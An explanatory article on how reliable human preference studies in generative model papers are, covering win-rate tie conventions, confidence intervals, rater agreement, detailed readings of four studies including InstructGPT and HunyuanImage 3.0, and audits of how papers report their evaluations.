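# How reliable are the human preference studies in generative model papers?

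## What a human preference study is and what it is used to show

In a human preference study, people judge outputs of two or more generative models so that researchers can compare the models. A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material from an input, usually a written request called a prompt. Papers that introduce a new model often use such a study to support their main claim. The researchers show people an output from the new model beside one from a rival, ask which is better, and report how often people preferred the new model's output. The people who answer are called raters (also annotators, evaluators, labelers or participants), and a judgement is one rater's answer about one output or one pair of outputs.

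Papers use the same design to support claims about aligned models, which are generators that developers have trained further on human preferences or instructions to produce outputs people want. A preference study is the most direct test of this training, because its goal was to satisfy human preferences.

### Why researchers ask people

Asking people is slow and expensive, and automatic scores are available. The trouble is that the scores often disagree with people.

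For images the standard automatic score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Researchers pass a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, an older image-recognition network that turns each picture into a list of numbers. They treat each set as a bell-shaped cloud of points and compute how far apart the two clouds lie:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

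Here μ_r and μ_g are the centres of the real and generated clouds, Σ_r and Σ_g describe their spread and shape, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. The score applies to a whole set of images, not to a single image, and doesn't take the prompts into account. To check whether an image fits its prompt, researchers often use CLIPScore. *A Survey on Quality Metrics for Text-to-Image Generation*, by Hartwig, Engel and colleagues, explains that one network turns the prompt into a vector and another does the same for the image. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, rescaled, with negative values set to zero.

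*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared both scores with human ratings. The study used each of four models to generate images for the same 1,000 captions, added the real photographs, and collected three ratings per image on five-point scales. CogView2 had the best FID of the four models, 29.57 against 32.19 for Stable Diffusion. But Stable Diffusion had the highest mean rating for realism among the models, 3.09, followed by GLIDE, which had the worst FID, and then CogView2, with 2.19. On inspection, CogView2's images had more irregular textures, a defect that its FID did not reflect.

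CLIPScore also disagreed with human raters. It gave pictures from a model named LAFITE a score of 0.82, higher than the 0.76 it gave real photographs paired with their own captions, although raters judged the photographs a far closer match. LAFITE's training had included an objective built on CLIP, the network used to compute CLIPScore, so the training had raised the score itself.

Newer generators have overtaken those four models, but the mismatch persists. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that real images held back from ImageNet, a standard image collection, get an FID of 1.68, while many recent generators reach about 1.5 or lower. By this measure, the generated images are closer to real photographs than other real photographs are, yet people can still easily tell the generated images from real ones. *MARBLE* (2026), a paper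 on training image generators, reports that CLIPScore has a correlation of 0.00 with human ratings of image quality and 0.09 with ratings of how well the image matches the prompt.

Researchers have responded by training scores on human preferences. In the *MARBLE* data, several of these scores agree better with raters. However, they also pick up people's biases. *Guidance Matters* (2026) warns that such scores favour bright, saturated pictures, so a generator can score higher through a setting that strengthens colours. Human raters also disagree with one another to some extent. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), which tests whether pictures meet cultural expectations, the raters' rankings correlated with one another at only 0.38, and the best automatic score's correlation with the raters was lower.

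Text raises the same difficulty, because a long answer has no single correct version to compare it with. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to screen papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2023 to 2025. Of 3,620 papers on generating longer texts, 1,891 included human evaluation. By its counts, the share with human evaluation fell from 61 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025, while the use of LLM judges (language models in place of human raters) appears to have grown. Researchers who use LLM judges also need human judgements to check whether those judges are any good.

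### From prompts to a conclusion

The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), which introduced an image generator from the Chinese company Tencent, contains a typical large study. The developers wrote 1,000 prompts intended to cover a balanced range of situations. Each model produced one image per prompt, so the developers could not pick the best of several, and the rival models ran on their default settings. More than 100 professional evaluators then compared the images by overall impression, voting Good, Same or Bad. The developers used the votes to compute a "relative win rate" of 14.10 per cent over HunyuanImage 2.1, which they described as the previous best open-source model, and concluded that theirs was now the most powerful. The relative win rates against three closed commercial models were 1.17, 2.64 and 5.00 per cent, and the developers claimed only comparable quality to those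 models.

Human preference studies always follow roughly the same steps. Researchers draw a prompt set, generate outputs, recruit raters, show them the outputs, collect judgements, compute a figure and state a conclusion. They have a good deal of freedom at each step. For *FOCUS* (2025), a paper on pictures with several subjects, 50 participants made 40 choices each, or 2,000 judgements, on images from a pool of 150 prompts. The question began, "Which image renders all subjects of the prompt correctly?" If both images did equally well, participants were to pick the one they liked better. For *Endogenous Reprompting* (2026), six raters saw pairs in random order, without knowing which model had made which image, and chose the one that better carried out an instruction while preserving the subject. Both studies report how often one model beat another, but their raters used different criteria,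 so a win means something different in each.

Some studies show raters one output at a time. Otani and colleagues chose this method because a picture can win a pairwise comparison simply because its rival is weak, and the result loses its meaning once the rival is out of date. However, rating single outputs is harder, and the answers are noisier. The result may be a mean score, which Otani and colleagues calculated by averaging the three ratings of each picture and then averaging over pictures, or a success rate. *Towards a Multimodal Aesthetic Agent for Photographic Reference Grading* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that raters counted 74 per cent of its system's photo edits as successful, 9 percentage points more than for GPT-Image-2.5. Unlike win rates, success rates are counted separately for each system, so two systems could both score 74 per cent, or both 20.

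### Win rates and what happens to the ties

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred a model's output. Its distance from 50 per cent is the preference margin, written δ, so a win rate of 56 per cent has a margin of 6 points, or 0.06. Many studies also let raters answer that the two outputs are equally good, and the definition of a win rate doesn't specify how to count those answers.

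Suppose raters make 100 comparisons. The new model wins 45, loses 35 and ties 20.

| Treatment of the 20 ties | Calculation for the new model | New model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 45 / (45 + 35) | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| Split them, half a win to each side | (45 + 10) / 100 | 55% | 45% |
| Count them as non-wins | 45 / 100 | 45% | 35% |

Dropping ties and splitting them always put the same model ahead, but splitting shrinks the margin δ by the proportion of ties. With 20 per cent ties, δ falls from 6.25 points to 5. Counting ties as non-wins is more misleading, because the two models' win rates no longer add up to 100 per cent and a model that beat its rival can have a win rate below one half. A reader who sees "45 per cent" without the loss rate could think that the winning model lost.

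Papers use all three conventions for ties. *GIANTS* (2026), on predicting scientific insights, drops ties from a win rate based on two doctoral students' scores. *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026), on image editing, and *Endogenous Reprompting* count a tie as half a win for each side. The formula in *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), on the models that score outputs during training, keeps ties in the denominator but gives neither side credit. *CoArena* (2026), on comparing AI agents, calls half a win per side the standard approximation. Its rating formula also counts the verdict "both unacceptable" as a tie, so two excellent outputs and two useless ones affect the ranking in the same way.

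Ties barely change a lopsided result, but they can noticeably reduce a narrow margin, because raters see no difference most often when the models are close. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between answers from unnamed models. The median tie rate was 11.4 per cent across model pairs with plenty of votes, and 21.1 per cent among pairs whose margin was 10 points or less. The invented example above is therefore roughly typical of a close contest. The tenth-percentile margin was 13.3 points with ties dropped and 10.5 with ties split.

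HunyuanImage's developers present a win rate of 14.10 per cent as a victory, although a win rate that low, in the ordinary sense, would usually mean a heavy defeat. The text gives no formula, but the most natural reading is the share of Good votes minus the share of Bad votes. On that reading, the ordinary win rate is about 57 per cent, counting each tie as half a win. The 1.17 per cent lead over one commercial model becomes a win rate of 50.6 per cent, which is barely above even.

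### Intervals and agreement

The win rate would probably have been slightly different if the researchers had used other prompts or raters. A confidence interval is a range around the reported figure that shows how large such chance differences are likely to be. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true win rate, meaning the rate they would get with unlimited similar prompts and raters. For 45 wins in 80 decisive judgements, the interval runs from about 45 to 67 per cent. This includes 50, so the study has not shown which model people prefer. For 450 wins in 800, the win rate is the same but the interval is only 53 to 60 per cent, which makes chance a poor explanation for the lead. Both calculations assume that the judgements are independent, which is not the case when the same raters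 or prompts recur.

Otani and colleagues drew a smaller number of captions at random from their 1,000, computed each model's mean score, and repeated this 500 times. When they drew few captions, the models' score ranges overlapped heavily, so a team using a small prompt set could have ranked the models differently by chance alone.

An agreement coefficient measures whether raters give the same answer to the same item. The raw percentage of matching answers can overstate agreement. When nearly every output is acceptable, two raters can agree almost all the time by ticking "acceptable" without looking. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha therefore correct for the agreement expected by chance. They equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, and fall below 0 if raters agree less often than chance would predict. This correction can also mislead.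 In a test of *ragR* (2026), software for assessing systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, two annotators differed on just 1 of 30 statements, yet kappa was 0. One of them had marked every statement as supported, which made the agreement expected by chance as high as the agreement observed.

For captions of everyday photographs, Otani and colleagues measured agreement between raters and obtained an alpha of 0.41 for realism and 0.48 for the match to the prompt. On DrawBench, a collection of deliberately difficult prompts, the values dropped to 0.13 and 0.19. Low agreement does not imply a wide confidence interval. If people's tastes split 55 to 45 on every pair of pictures, agreement will stay near zero however many raters take part, but adding raters will still narrow the interval around 55 per cent.

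### Three meanings of "reliable"

A preference study can be called reliable because repeating it would give the same result, because the result would hold with other kinds of raters and other prompts, or because it measures what the paper claims it measures. A study may meet any one of these criteria without meeting all three.

Researchers who repeat published language studies have borrowed terms for repeating a measurement from metrology, the science of measurement. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024), which reports flaws in every experiment selected for a programme of repeat runs, defines these terms. To rerun or repeat an experiment is to run it again in the same way, except for clearly stated differences that nobody chose, such as the original raters no longer being available. Repeatability is the precision of the measurement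 across such reruns, meaning how close together the numbers fall. Reproducibility is its precision when researchers change conditions on purpose, for instance by replacing crowd workers with specialists or using a new prompt set.

Elsewhere, the meanings of "repeatability" and "reproducibility" are much less settled. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a "bewildering range" of overlapping terms with conflicting meanings, and gives "reproducibility under same conditions" as another name for repeatability. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) stresses that in metrology both terms apply to measurements, never to conclusions, and that neither has any meaning until the conditions are specified. The difference between measurements and conclusions matters when a preference study is repeated. If a win rate of 51 per cent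 becomes 49, the measurement has repeated very well but the winner has changed. If 75 becomes 60, the winner is the same, but the measurement has repeated poorly and nobody should quote the original margin.

Repeating a preference study cannot establish its validity, meaning whether the result measures what the paper claims. If raters judge pictures by overall impression, every run will measure overall impression, even if the paper's claim is about accuracy or usefulness. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) gives an example from Earth observation, where researchers add synthetic images to the data that train land-cover mapping systems. People overrated images that were less useful for that purpose, so a win for realism in that setting would not show that the images improve mapping. FID was misleading in the other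 direction. Adding one generator's images worsened it from 2.09 to 21.27, while the mapping score rose slightly, from 76.5 to 77.6.

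## Four preference studies of aligned models, read in detail

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained further on human preferences, is one of the best-known early aligned models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. Three later studies make similar claims but use very different designs. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) covers image generators whose training rewarded properties that can be checked automatically, including one trained on a task collection called VVR-Easy. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) asked 107 people to judge COALA, a low-compute method of training language models on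 preferences. The third is Tencent's study of HunyuanImage 3.0.

| | InstructGPT (text, 2022) | VVR-Easy (images, 2026) | COALA (text, 2026) | HunyuanImage 3.0 (images, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI who did well in a screening test, plus a second, unscreened group | Three annotators | 107 volunteers, 50 from a deep learning class and 57 from the technology industry | More than 100 professional evaluators; recruitment not stated |
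| Question | Which answer they prefer, putting truthfulness and harmlessness first | Which image they prefer given the prompt, ties allowed | Which of four answers is most helpful, or which of four film reviews is most positive | Good, Same or Bad by overall impression; exact wording not stated |
| Prompt set | Requests from OpenAI customers whose data played no part in training | 400 prompts, 80 from each of five suites | 25 questions for each of two datasets | 1,000 prompts by the developers |
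| Judgements | One for most comparisons | Three per pair, 1,200 in all | 107 per question, 5,350 in all | Not stated |
| Agreement | 72.6% in the main group, 77.3% in the second | 83.8% when both raters chose an image; Fleiss' kappa 0.49 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Interval | 95%, on every win rate | 95%, from resampling prompts | 95%, Wald formula with n = 107 | Not stated |
| Main result | 85 ± 3% against GPT-3 | Ahead with every rater in every suite | 39.1 ± 9.2% and 42.7 ± 9.4% | "Relative win rate" of 14.10% over HunyuanImage 2.1 |

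The total for COALA is inferred from the results for individual questions. Feng and Pilanci print results for 14 questions, and every percentage is a whole number of 107ths, so all 107 people seem to have answered every question.

The releases these papers describe are of little help in rechecking the votes. OpenAI released model outputs for public language tasks, Feng and Pilanci released their code and a training dataset, and Tencent released its model's code and weights. Feng and Pilanci's per-question results are the closest to raw votes, and they are very informative.

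### InstructGPT and a better-prompted rival

The contractors who judged InstructGPT had also helped train it. They wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings, and trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. If the same contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers, it may have been only because the model had learned their particular tastes.

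Ouyang and colleagues tested this by hiring a second group of labelers from the same vendors. These labelers had produced no training data, yet they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. The team also divided its labelers into five groups and repeatedly trained reward models on data from four of them. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4 per cent of the time and those of labelers in the remaining group 69.6 per cent of the time. This small drop suggests that the labelers' preferences were similar.

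The choice of baseline mattered more. GPT-3 was trained to continue text, so a bare instruction is not the best way to get a good answer from it. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a prefix to put before the instruction, and the team kept the one that scored best with the reward model. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85 ± 3 to 71 ± 4 per cent when GPT-3 had such a prefix. The preference margin δ fell from 35 points to 21, so better prompting removed two-fifths of the original lead. To its credit, OpenAI published both figures. Customers had written the test prompts with InstructGPT models in mind, so OpenAI also repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and found much the same result.

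If the intervals come from the usual formula for a proportion, they correspond to roughly 500 independent judgements for each figure. Even considerably wider intervals would leave both win rates well above 50 per cent. But the intervals don't show whether other sorts of people would agree. The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They judged requests written by other people, often without knowing what the answer was for. They also worked from OpenAI's instructions, which put helpfulness to the user first in training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

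Ouyang and colleagues discuss nearly all of this, and write that they do not claim their labelers or customers are the right source of preferences. The details they report support a strong conclusion about a specific setting. Contractors following OpenAI's guidelines clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 on requests from OpenAI's customers at the time, even when GPT-3 had a good prompt and the contractors had no part in the training.

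### Three raters, 400 pairs of images

The study in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* had only three raters, which looks like a weakness next to 40 contractors or 107 volunteers, but its design is otherwise careful. It makes two comparisons, each on 200 prompts. The first compares a model before and after training on VVR-Easy. The second tests whether a model trained on GenEval2, another task collection, improves when VVR-Easy is mixed in. Both images in a pair started from the same random seed, the number that fixes the random element in generation, which reduces the role of chance in the comparison. The raters did not know which model had made which image, and the left-right order gave them no clue.

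All three raters judged all 400 pairs. The researchers averaged the three answers for each prompt, counting a tie as half a win. They then computed the interval by bootstrapping over prompts: they drew many random samples from their set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the win rate for each sample to see how much it varied. This method correctly treats three answers about one pair of images as one data point. The interval shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts, but not how much it depends on the choice of raters.

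The result is convincing because each rater, taken alone, favoured the model with VVR-Easy training in all five suites of both comparisons. If the training had made no difference, a given rater would favour that model in all ten groups only about once in a thousand tries. The 83.8 per cent agreement figure leaves out every pair that either rater called a tie, while the kappa of 0.49 includes ties as a third answer and corrects for chance. So the raters mostly agreed about which image was better when they both saw a difference, but agreed less about whether there was a difference.

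Most of the prompts came from established suites such as DrawBench, and the 80 from the researchers' own task family did not appear in VVR-Easy. The study is good evidence that the training improved images across these kinds of prompts, as judged by three people. Measuring how large the preference would be among the public would require a study with more raters.

### What 39 per cent means with four options

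In Feng and Pilanci's survey, each question came with four answers, all from versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One version had learned only from example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The others were trained further on preferences, using either COALA or one of two established methods, DPO and ORPO. Participants picked one answer without knowing which method had produced it.

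| Share of choices | COALA | DPO | ORPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational questions, "most helpful" | 39.1% | 28.8% | 15.5% | 16.6% |
| Film reviews, "most positive" | 42.7% | 24.8% | 20.1% | 12.4% |

These win rates differ from InstructGPT's 85 per cent because people chose among four options instead of two. Random choices would give each method 25 per cent, so COALA's 39.1 per cent is above chance, but about 61 per cent of the choices went to other options. Among the choices that went to either COALA or DPO, COALA received 57.6 per cent on the educational questions and 63.3 per cent on the film reviews. Those figures are easier to compare with an ordinary win rate, but they would equal one only if the other two options did not affect how people chose between COALA and DPO.

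Similar answers may have split the vote in the survey. Suppose that 60 people in 100 like plain answers and 40 like ornate ones, and that they choose among two plain answers and one ornate one. If the 60 divide evenly, each plain answer gets 30 votes and the ornate one wins with 40, although most people would have preferred either plain answer to it. On the Cold War, the COALA, DPO and SFT answers all opened by calling it a period of tension between the two sides, in almost the same words. COALA got 51.4 per cent of the choices, SFT 20.6 and DPO, by subtraction, 3.7. It's hard to know how those people would have chosen between COALA and DPO alone. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), on training image generators, also compared similar options. Its 30 graduate students made 600 choices, each among four images from the base model or versions tuned in different ways.

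### The interval around 39.1 per cent

Feng and Pilanci computed their interval with the Wald formula, the standard textbook approximation for a proportion:

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.391 and n = 107, p(1 − p) is 0.238. Dividing by 107 gives 0.00223, whose square root is 0.047, and 1.96 times that is 0.092. The interval is therefore 39.1 ± 9.2 per cent, or 29.9 to 48.3, which matches the published interval.

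The formula assumes n independent answers, as in a survey where 107 people answer one question each. Here each person answered 25 questions per dataset. If Feng and Pilanci had treated all 2,675 answers as independent, the interval would have been ± 1.8 points, which is probably far too narrow, because somebody who likes brief answers will tend to pick them repeatedly. (Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem in training. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, and when they shuffled such pairs together as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted.) Feng and Pilanci made the cautious choice and used the number of people. For differences between people, the resulting ± 9.2 is if anything too wide, since a person's average over 25 answers varies less than a single answer.

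The interval doesn't account for the choice of questions, which made a big difference. COALA's share was 30.8 per cent on the question about the most valuable work of art and 65.4 per cent on the one about sonatas. Feng and Pilanci print seven of the 25 educational questions with their results. On those seven, COALA averages 53.7 per cent and DPO 22.3. If the overall figures of 39.1 and 28.8 are plain averages over all 25 questions, COALA must have averaged about 33.4 per cent and DPO about 31.3 on the 18 unprinted questions. The seven printed questions would then account for roughly 85 per cent of COALA's lead over DPO. On the film reviews, COALA's average was about the same on the seven printed prompts (43.0 per cent) as it was overall (42.7).

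Feng and Pilanci point out that the lower end of COALA's interval on the educational questions is above the upper ends for SFT and ORPO. They don't make the same comparison with DPO, whose interval reaches 37.4 per cent and overlaps with COALA's. Overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so it is better to compute an interval for the difference itself. For two shares of the same vote this is

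(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

With n = 107 again, COALA's lead over DPO is 10.3 ± 15.5 points on the educational questions, an interval that includes zero, and 17.9 ± 15.2 points on the film reviews, an interval that does not. Because n = 107 is a cautious choice, an analysis of the individual answers might find a real lead on these educational questions, but it would not settle whether the lead holds on other questions.

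An automatic test also suggests that the two methods are close on educational material. After training on the educational data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.90 per cent with COALA and 40.68 per cent with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers against GPT-4's.

The survey supports the claim that these volunteers chose COALA's answers more often than those of SFT and ORPO on both tasks, and more often than DPO's on the film reviews. They judged the film reviews by how positive they were, which is the quality the training aimed at, but a very positive review can easily be a bad one. Feng and Pilanci go too far when they also treat the interval as evidence for "stable and monotonically increasing" performance. That phrase describes how scores changed during training, which a survey of finished answers cannot test. Still, COALA needed less than a fifth of DPO's computation on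 this model, so even matching DPO would be a good result. Outsiders can work most of this out only because Feng and Pilanci published their questions, formula and consent form.

### Narrow leads on 1,000 prompts

The HunyuanImage 3.0 study used far more prompts than COALA's and probably many more judgements, but its published account is much less detailed. If the "relative win rate" in the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* is the share of Good votes minus the share of Bad votes, it is the same measure that *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), on AI search, calls net gain. HunyuanImage's 5.00 per cent lead over OpenAI's GPT-Image would then equal a win rate of 52.5 per cent, counting each tie as half a win. *HY-WU (Part I)* reports that its own system trailed one rival by 52.4 to 47.6 on that scale, and describes the gap as modest.

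The number of votes is unclear from the text. If each of the 1,000 prompts received exactly one vote, any net gain would be a multiple of 0.1 per cent, but the leads over two commercial models are 1.17 per cent (Seedream 4.0) and 2.64 per cent (Nano Banana). Perhaps several people judged each pair, some pairs were dropped, or the formula is different.

It is still possible to estimate how precise such a study would be. For a net gain g from N independent votes, of which a share d were Good or Bad, the 95 per cent interval is

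g ± 1.96 √((d − g²)/N)

With 1,000 votes and no ties, the interval around each lead is about ±6.2 points. If half the votes were ties, it is ±4.4. The interval for the 14.10 per cent lead over HunyuanImage 2.1 excludes zero in both cases. For the lead over GPT-Image, it would exclude zero only if more than about 35 per cent of the votes were ties. That threshold rises to 82 per cent for Nano Banana and an implausible 96 per cent for Seedream 4.0. Several votes per pair would narrow these intervals, though by less than the number of votes suggests if the evaluators tended to agree.

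Tencent had described an earlier study, for *Hunyuan-DiT* (2024), more fully. It trained evaluators in the standards, and several of them judged each image independently. The score for a prompt was the share of evaluators who found the image acceptable. Tencent then combined the scores, weighting them by prompt category. Other recent reports vary just as much in design. For the *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), evaluators gave anonymous images a pass or a fail on seven qualities, while the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) relies on votes from a public arena.

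The HunyuanImage developers did well to use many prompts and not to pick the best of several images. They also claimed only comparable quality to the commercial models when discussing the votes, although their introduction describes performance "comparable to, or surpassing" that of leading closed models. The details they give support the conclusion that evaluators preferred HunyuanImage 3.0 to its predecessor, version 2.1, on overall impression. It was the most powerful open-source model only if version 2.1 had been the best until then, which this study did not test. The published figures cannot show that it beat Seedream 4.0 or Nano Banana, and whether it beat GPT-Image depends on the number of ties, which the text does not give.

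## What papers report about their studies and what they leave out

Gaps like those in the HunyuanImage 3.0 report are common. Several research groups have checked large batches of papers and counted how many report each detail of their human evaluations. These audits cover ratings and yes-or-no judgements as well as preference votes, but readers need much the same information about all three.

### Image and video papers

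Otani and colleagues began their work on rating methods by surveying 37 papers on text-to-image generation. They searched three large computer vision conferences (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV) from 2017 to 2022 and added some recent papers from elsewhere, such as those introducing GLIDE and DreamBooth. Seventeen of the 37 used only automatic scores.

Of the 20 papers with human evaluation, 18 gave the number of outputs that people judged, but only 11 gave the number of raters and four gave the number of ratings per output. Without that last figure, a reader can't interpret the total number of judgements. A thousand judgements could come from 1,000 prompts judged once each or from 50 prompts judged 20 times each, and the second study would be much weaker evidence about how the models handle other prompts.

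Of the 20 papers, only three stated where the raters came from, two mentioned any qualifications that raters had to meet, three mentioned payment, and none reported inter-rater agreement. All 20 gave the question that raters were asked and the answer options, but only five gave the instructions.

The survey stops in 2022, and there seems to be no later count of the same kind for text-to-image papers. Reporting may have improved since then. The closest evidence is about video. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examined 89 papers published since 2016. Forty-four of them used only automatic scores, which leaves about 45 with human evaluation. Two reported inter-rater agreement. Nine described the interface that raters used, and none shared its code. The interface matters because video models produce clips of different sizes and resolutions.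 Most teams showed the clips unaltered or only rescaled, so raters could have been responding partly to the format.

Most of the video teams recruited raters themselves instead of using a crowdsourcing platform, and only eight papers described training them. In ten studies, raters directly gave their overall preference, while other studies divided quality into as many as 16 criteria. As in the older image papers, many teams judged fewer than 100 outputs per model.

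Two other publications on images support the same conclusion, although neither counted papers. *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer* (2024) reviews methods that redraw one picture in the style of another. It reports that user studies in this area mostly give preference rates or vote totals, with little attention to whether the differences could be due to chance. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) describes human experiments on generative models as common but often ad hoc. It also presents a far larger study, with 1,036 participants and more than 207,000 responses, in which at least 25 people judged the images from each of 41 models. Few teams could afford a study of that size for every new model.

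### Papers on generated text

For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues read 165 papers with human evaluations, published from 2000 to 2019 at two meetings on language generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single criterion. The researchers did not define the criterion in 279 of these evaluations, and in 311 they did not print the question that raters answered.

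The names of the criteria were also a poor guide to what raters had judged, so Howcroft's team tried to infer it from the rest of each paper. The team concluded that the papers used 204 different names for 71 distinct criteria, and that "fluency" had 15 different meanings. A system that won on fluency might have had better grammar, been easier to read, or sounded more like a person.

The exact figure of 15 is uncertain because the team members often disagreed about what a paper had evaluated. In a test on ten other papers, nine team members reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.12 on this point, and the five most consistent reached 0.25. The team revised its instructions before the final round. Some of the disagreement came from the team's scheme, which let one reader match a name to several criteria while another chose just one. But the team members were specialists who spent 25 to 30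 minutes on each paper, so an ordinary reader is unlikely to do better.

The most detailed recent audit, by Mei and colleagues, covers papers on generating longer texts. Five people coded a sample of 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 by hand, looking for 20 details of the human evaluation. Not every detail applies to every study, so the team expected a well-documented paper to report about 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, and only five papers reported more than 13.

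Nearly all the papers (98 per cent) named the criteria, 85 per cent gave the number of outputs judged and 77 per cent gave the number of raters. About half included guidelines for the raters, 46 per cent gave agreement figures, 29 per cent reported payment, and 28 per cent included an image or the code of the interface. Fewer than 10 per cent gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval for the human results. No paper used a power analysis, which is a calculation of how many judgements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

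Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study had three raters and 170 outputs, with outputs ranging from 10 to 23,040. If 170 outputs meant 170 independent preference votes, the 95 per cent interval around an even split would be about ±7.5 percentage points, so a study of typical size could easily miss a modest preference. Apparently none of the researchers calculated this margin of error in advance, though they could have.

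Preference studies are a minority in this sample, with 22 per cent of the papers using pairwise comparison and 3 per cent using ranking. The rest used scales, categories or yes-or-no questions. The published results don't separate preference studies from the others, so the overall rates would be somewhat misleading if preference studies are documented unusually well or badly.

### Evaluations have poorer documentation than datasets

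People also label data for other purposes, most often to build a dataset that other researchers will use. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of work. They used a language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main language-processing venues. They counted tasks rather than papers because one paper can contain several tasks, each with its own raters and instructions.

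For each task they computed a reporting score:

score = number of applicable details reported / number of applicable details

Ten details apply to every task, including how the team recruited raters, how many there were, what training and expertise they had, how many items they judged and whether the team paid them. Others apply only to some studies, such as how crowd workers were screened, if the study used them, and the raters' age, gender, nationality, country of residence and politics, if the task concerns subjective or social language.

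The score measures how fully a paper documents its study, not the study's quality. Suppose three hired assistants each rate the same 100 answers, and the paper reports how the team recruited them, their expertise, their number and the number of answers. Under the published rules, 11 details apply, the ten general ones plus agreement, so the score is 4/11, or 0.36. If one assistant had done all the rating, agreement would no longer apply, and the same four details would give a higher score of 4/10, or 0.40, although the design is weaker.

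Over the whole period, tasks that evaluated a model's outputs had lower scores than tasks that built a dataset. Kunilovskaya's team also fitted a regression to predict whether a paper reported at least one of four quality measures: rater training, an agreement coefficient, filtering of poor answers, or a way of settling disagreements. Papers were substantially more likely to report one for dataset-building tasks, even after allowing for the year of publication. The same was true of reporting recruitment and payment. The regression did not allow for the paper's topic, which could explain part of the difference.

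A likely reason for the gap is that labels are the main product of a dataset paper, and reviewers look at them closely. In a paper about a new model, the human evaluation may take up only a few paragraphs near the end, even though it often supports the paper's main claim.

The audits by Otani, Mei and Kunilovskaya cover enough of the same details for a rough comparison. The last column combines Kunilovskaya's counts for two periods, and includes dataset building as well as evaluation.

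| Detail reported | Text-to-image papers, 2017–2022 | Papers on longer texts, 2024–2025 | Language annotation tasks, 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs or items | 18 of 20 | 85% | 86% |
| Number of raters | 11 of 20 | 77% | 63% |
| Inter-rater agreement | 0 of 20 | 46% | 40% |
| Instructions or guidelines | 5 of 20 | 52% | 34% |
| Payment | 3 of 20 | 29% | 56% |

Language papers look better than image papers on most rows, but they are also more recent. In the last column's data, the share of tasks with a stated number of raters rose from 49 per cent in 2018–2021 to 68 per cent in 2022–2025, and the share with accessible guidelines doubled from 20 to 40 per cent. Image papers may have improved in the same way. (Whether a conference checklist introduced in 2022 had anything to do with the rise is a separate question.)

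### How far to trust the audits

All these audits check whether a detail is present, not whether it is adequate, so if anything they make reporting look better than it is. Mei and colleagues deliberately gave credit for any information. By that rule, the HunyuanImage report would get credit for its number of evaluators, although it gives only "more than 100". The COALA survey would get credit for its confidence interval, although the interval doesn't account for the large differences between questions.

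A paper may not report everything the researchers did. For example, a team may train its raters carefully but cut the description to fit a page limit. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a missing detail does not show that the practice was missing. This matters when judging the researchers, but it matters less when deciding whether to believe a win rate, because readers can't give much weight to a precaution that the paper never mentions.

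The percentages also depend heavily on definitions. Mei's coders looked for a recruitment platform and found one in 35 per cent of papers. Kunilovskaya's team accepted any description of where raters came from, such as "students" or the authors themselves, and found one for 90 per cent of tasks. Kunilovskaya's team was stricter about guidelines, which had to be complete enough for somebody else to repeat the work, while Mei's coders accepted a description of the task and instructions. The payment row in the table is also hard to compare, because the 56 per cent includes tasks where raters evidently worked for free.

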